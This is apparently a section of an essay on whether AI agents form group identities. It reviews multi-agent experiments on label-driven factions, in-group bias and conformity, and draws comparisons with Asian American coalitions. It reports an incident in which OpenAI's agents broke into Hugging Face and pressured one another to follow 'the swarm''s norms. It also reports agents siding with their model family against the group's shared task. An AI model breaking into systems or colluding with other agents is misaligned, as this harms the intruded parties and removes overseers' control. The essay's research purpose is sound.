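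Tajfel's experiments had the same limit, but historians and survey researchers can directly study human identities that last for decades. There is very little comparable evidence about AI systems from outside the laboratory. One example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soffer and colleagues cite investigators' reports that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressured one another to follow the group's norms. No experimenter had given them those names. However, the agents all came from one company and were working together, so the names may have meant something more like a team than AI in general.

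## AI models told which model family they belong to

A pan-ethnic organization can split along subgroup lines, as the Asian Pacific student association at Irvine did when its Filipino members left in 1999. Model families such as Qwen and Gemma might divide AI systems in the same way. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority more often when it came from their own family, but they tested each model alone and invented its peers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put agents from different families in one group with a shared task and varied only what the agents knew about each other's identity.

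### Electing a leader

The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight families, drawn from Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen, GLM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They played two games that the whole group won or lost together. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each setup 50 times, sometimes with families of equal size and sometimes with one larger than the rest.

In Leader Election, the agents had to agree on a representative who would speak to humans for the group and pass on the humans' orders. In a group of 12, each agent's instructions gave its own name and family, such as "agent_3, a Qwen agent", and listed the names and families of the others. Each round, an agent read the messages it had received in the previous round, voted for a leader (possibly itself), and picked two agents to receive its vote and a short message. It didn't see what the others wrote to each other. A candidate needed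 at least nine of the twelve votes to win, and the group failed if nobody had won after 20 rounds.

In the other game, Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one agent at a time, and each removal needs about two-thirds of the votes. A group of 12 with families of equal size wins if it gets down to three agents in time. Neither game rewards an agent for supporting its own family.

The researchers ran both games with true family labels, with no labels, and with labels shuffled so that every agent received a false one. They also replaced the family names with colors such as teal and maroon.

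### Factions that follow the label

Del Giudice and colleagues measured factions by counting how often an agent that heard from another matched the sender's earlier vote in the next round. A standard algorithm then grouped agents that often followed each other into clusters. The scores in the table show how closely these clusters match the labels or the true families, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (an exact match). Each range covers all the group sizes and compositions.

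| What the agents were told | What the clusters are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | True family | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family | True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family | Announced family | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False family | True family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Colors that cut across families | Announced color | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

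Without labels, agents from the same family hardly stuck together at all. With labels, factions appeared in every setup.

The shuffled labels test whether members of a family side with each other for a reason other than the label, such as a similar way of writing. If they did, Qwen models told that they were Gemma or Nemotron should still have voted with other Qwen models. Instead, they mostly voted with agents that shared their announced label. The two highest scores for true families in the shuffled games, 0.18 and 0.29, come from groups of nine in which the shuffle necessarily gave all members of one family the same false label.

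In round 9 of one election, a Qwen model labeled a GPT model in its instructions switched its vote to a GPT candidate, explaining that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Another Qwen model, which thought it was a Nemotron, voted for itself and claimed to be neutral between GPT and Qwen.

These models had little basis for rejecting a false label because they can't reliably identify their own family, whereas a Korean American told that she is Filipino would know that she isn't. When researchers asked the models which family they belonged to without giving a label, the models named the right one in 35 percent of answers. Given a false label, they repeated it 78 percent of the time and named their true family 11 percent of the time.

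The colors show that agents don't need a meaningful name to form factions. In Exclusion, colors that cut across families matched the clusters even better than family names did. Agents may have used labels more to coordinate than out of loyalty. Twelve agents that otherwise differ only in their numbers have to agree on one candidate or one victim, and the label is the most obvious way to tell them apart. In the first round of one Exclusion game, an agent labeled Nemotron reasoned that it didn't yet know the others' strategies, so it could try to coordinate with other Nemotron agents.

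The instructions for Leader Election may also have encouraged factions. They described the leader as the group's only direct channel to humans, and some agents argued that a leader from their own family would represent them better. But no family was large enough to elect a leader alone. In Posner's account, politicians appeal to a wider group when their own is too small to win, and most elections did end with a leader who had votes from several families.

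### The cost of the labels

Labels made the groups worse at their tasks. On average, success fell from 96 percent without labels to 81 percent with true family labels. The labeled groups also took about 30 percent more rounds and generated about 55 percent more text. Success fell least in elections with nine agents, from 100 to 96 percent, and most in Exclusion with 12 agents, from about 83 to 50 percent. These averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where 8 of 100 unlabeled groups succeeded and no labeled group did.

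Groups of agents also answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. In groups of nine, the share of correct answers fell from 82 to 75 percent when the agents were told each other's model families. On one question, a Qwen model had the right answer but voted for another Qwen model that had the wrong one, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later it changed its answer to match, and the group eventually submitted the wrong answer. The agent cited the family's reputation, so this case isn't clear evidence of loyalty.

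The single-nationality associations that Okamoto studied brought members and offices to Asian American coalitions, but the family labels in these games brought nothing comparable. Any agent could already write to any other, so the labels divided the agents without giving them a new way to organize. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend not telling agents which family the others belong to. That is easy with software, but the members of a coalition of Koreans and Filipinos already know where their parents came from.

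The factions still appeared when the researchers took Gemma out of the groups, and also when they ran every model with the same sampling settings. But all the models were open-weight and small by current standards, and the researchers designed both games themselves.

### Dividing copies of one model

Agents can divide by label even when they all run on the same model. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated societies of 20 agents, half labeled Kappa and half Tilon. Each society ran on one of six open-weight models. At each of 500 turns, an agent met a random partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticize it, gossip to it about a third agent, or stay neutral. Most of these actions raised or lowered a trust score between 0 and 1.

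When the labels were hidden, agents' average trust in their own group and in the other differed by less than 0.01. When the labels were visible, agents on all six models came to trust their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100. They didn't criticize or gossip more. They mostly directed their friendly actions toward their own group and stayed neutral toward the other, a bias that total counts of compliments and criticisms would not show. Agents running on Llama, for example, complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often.

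Lee also made cooperation scarce by allowing each agent only two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. Favoritism didn't increase in any of the models. But each agent had its own allowance and the groups weren't competing for the same prize, so this isn't a close parallel to Sherif's summer camps.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused to divide points in 24 percent of trials in one version of Tajfel's task. When the researchers gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality, it refused only about 2 percent of the time. When it did answer, it modestly favored its own group. This favoritism measured 0.22 to 0.25 on the researchers' index in the original task, but only 0.13 to 0.15 in a changed version. The model may therefore have been partly repeating a famous result from its training data.

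### Copying what the group does

In most of these experiments, an agent lost nothing by favoring its group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still favor their group when they lose something by giving points away. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, one at a time.

Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, first played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, across which Chen varied whether the agent could see the labels, whether it had the log, and whether it could keep points for itself.

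When agents couldn't keep points and had no log, the label alone had a large effect. GPT-4.1 mini gave the member of its own group about 6 points more than the outsider. When it could keep points, the gap shrank to about 2, and most other models changed similarly. Favoritism weakened, but part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps some of its points has fewer to divide unequally. In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four of its ten points. If it had divided the other six with the same bias as before, the gap would have been about 3.7 points, but it was about 2.6.

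When agents had to give up their own points to give to others, the log had a larger effect than the label. Having a log widened the gap by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, partly because agents with a log kept fewer points. These agents also favored strangers who had their group's label but hadn't appeared in earlier rounds.

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. The table shows the points three of the models gave to the member of their own group minus the points they gave to the outsider.

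| What the log showed | GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favored itself | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone split points evenly | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favored the other group | −6.4 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favored itself, but this member had been stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | −1.6 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favored the other group after seeing their own group do so, which they would not have done if they had a fixed loyalty to their own group. The stronger models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest OpenAI models still preferred their own member. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behavior they observe and don't acquire an identity.

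Some of the newest models barely favored their own group unless the log gave them a reason to. After playing real rounds, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 answers. It had opened every game with an even split, so its log contained no favoritism to copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split points evenly, and Opus hardly favored its own group even after seeing other agents do it. Leading models may therefore favor their own group less readily than the smaller models in the other experiments. The results for older and smaller models are also fragile, since rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the log's effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

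Chen's account could explain how factions grow in a game like Leader Election, as agents see others with the same label voting together, but not how they start, because the Nemotron agent in Exclusion proposed an alliance by family before it had seen anyone vote. However, agents in those games lost nothing by voting for their own family, and labels alone had their largest effect in Chen's experiments when favoritism required no sacrifice.

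### A common disadvantage

Some of Chen's experiments more closely resemble the grievances that have united human subgroups. For five scripted rounds, one group excluded the other, blamed it and took its points. A reactive identity should have made the victims favor their own group more afterwards, but the mistreatment had no consistent effect. Favoritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra's stated identification with its group became much stronger, but it still treated group members it had never met no better than outsiders.

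When a neutral third group was available, many of the victims gave up three of their ten points to leave their own group. All the agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra did so, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models. Most of those who left joined the neutral group. Chinese Americans similarly distanced themselves from Japanese Americans during the Second World War by wearing buttons that identified them as Chinese.

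In a separate experiment, Chen gave agents logs in which they had moved to another group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agents then favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one, though on three of the models, most agents still said they belonged to the old group.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were all OpenAI's, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), so the group names they reportedly used aren't evidence of unity among AI systems from different developers.

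None of these experiments gave agents from different families both a common "AI" label and a common disadvantage. Soffer and colleagues used the label, but the AI systems in their study had nothing at stake. Chen's agents shared a disadvantage, but their labels were arbitrary and each society used only one model. Del Giudice and colleagues mixed families without giving them a common name. Their unlabeled groups still cooperated well, so a mixed group's success at a shared task wouldn't show that a common label had united it.

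A better test would vary the label and the disadvantage separately, as in the imagined experiment with Korean and Filipino tenants. Agents from four model families would divide points among themselves and some human participants. Their instructions would either call them all "AI" or give them no common name, and the rules would either take points from all the agents or treat agents and humans alike. The agents should be able to keep points, so that helping another family leaves them with fewer. Another version could exempt one family from the penalty and penalize some of the humans, to test whether the exempt agents gave up more points for the other families than for the penalized humans.
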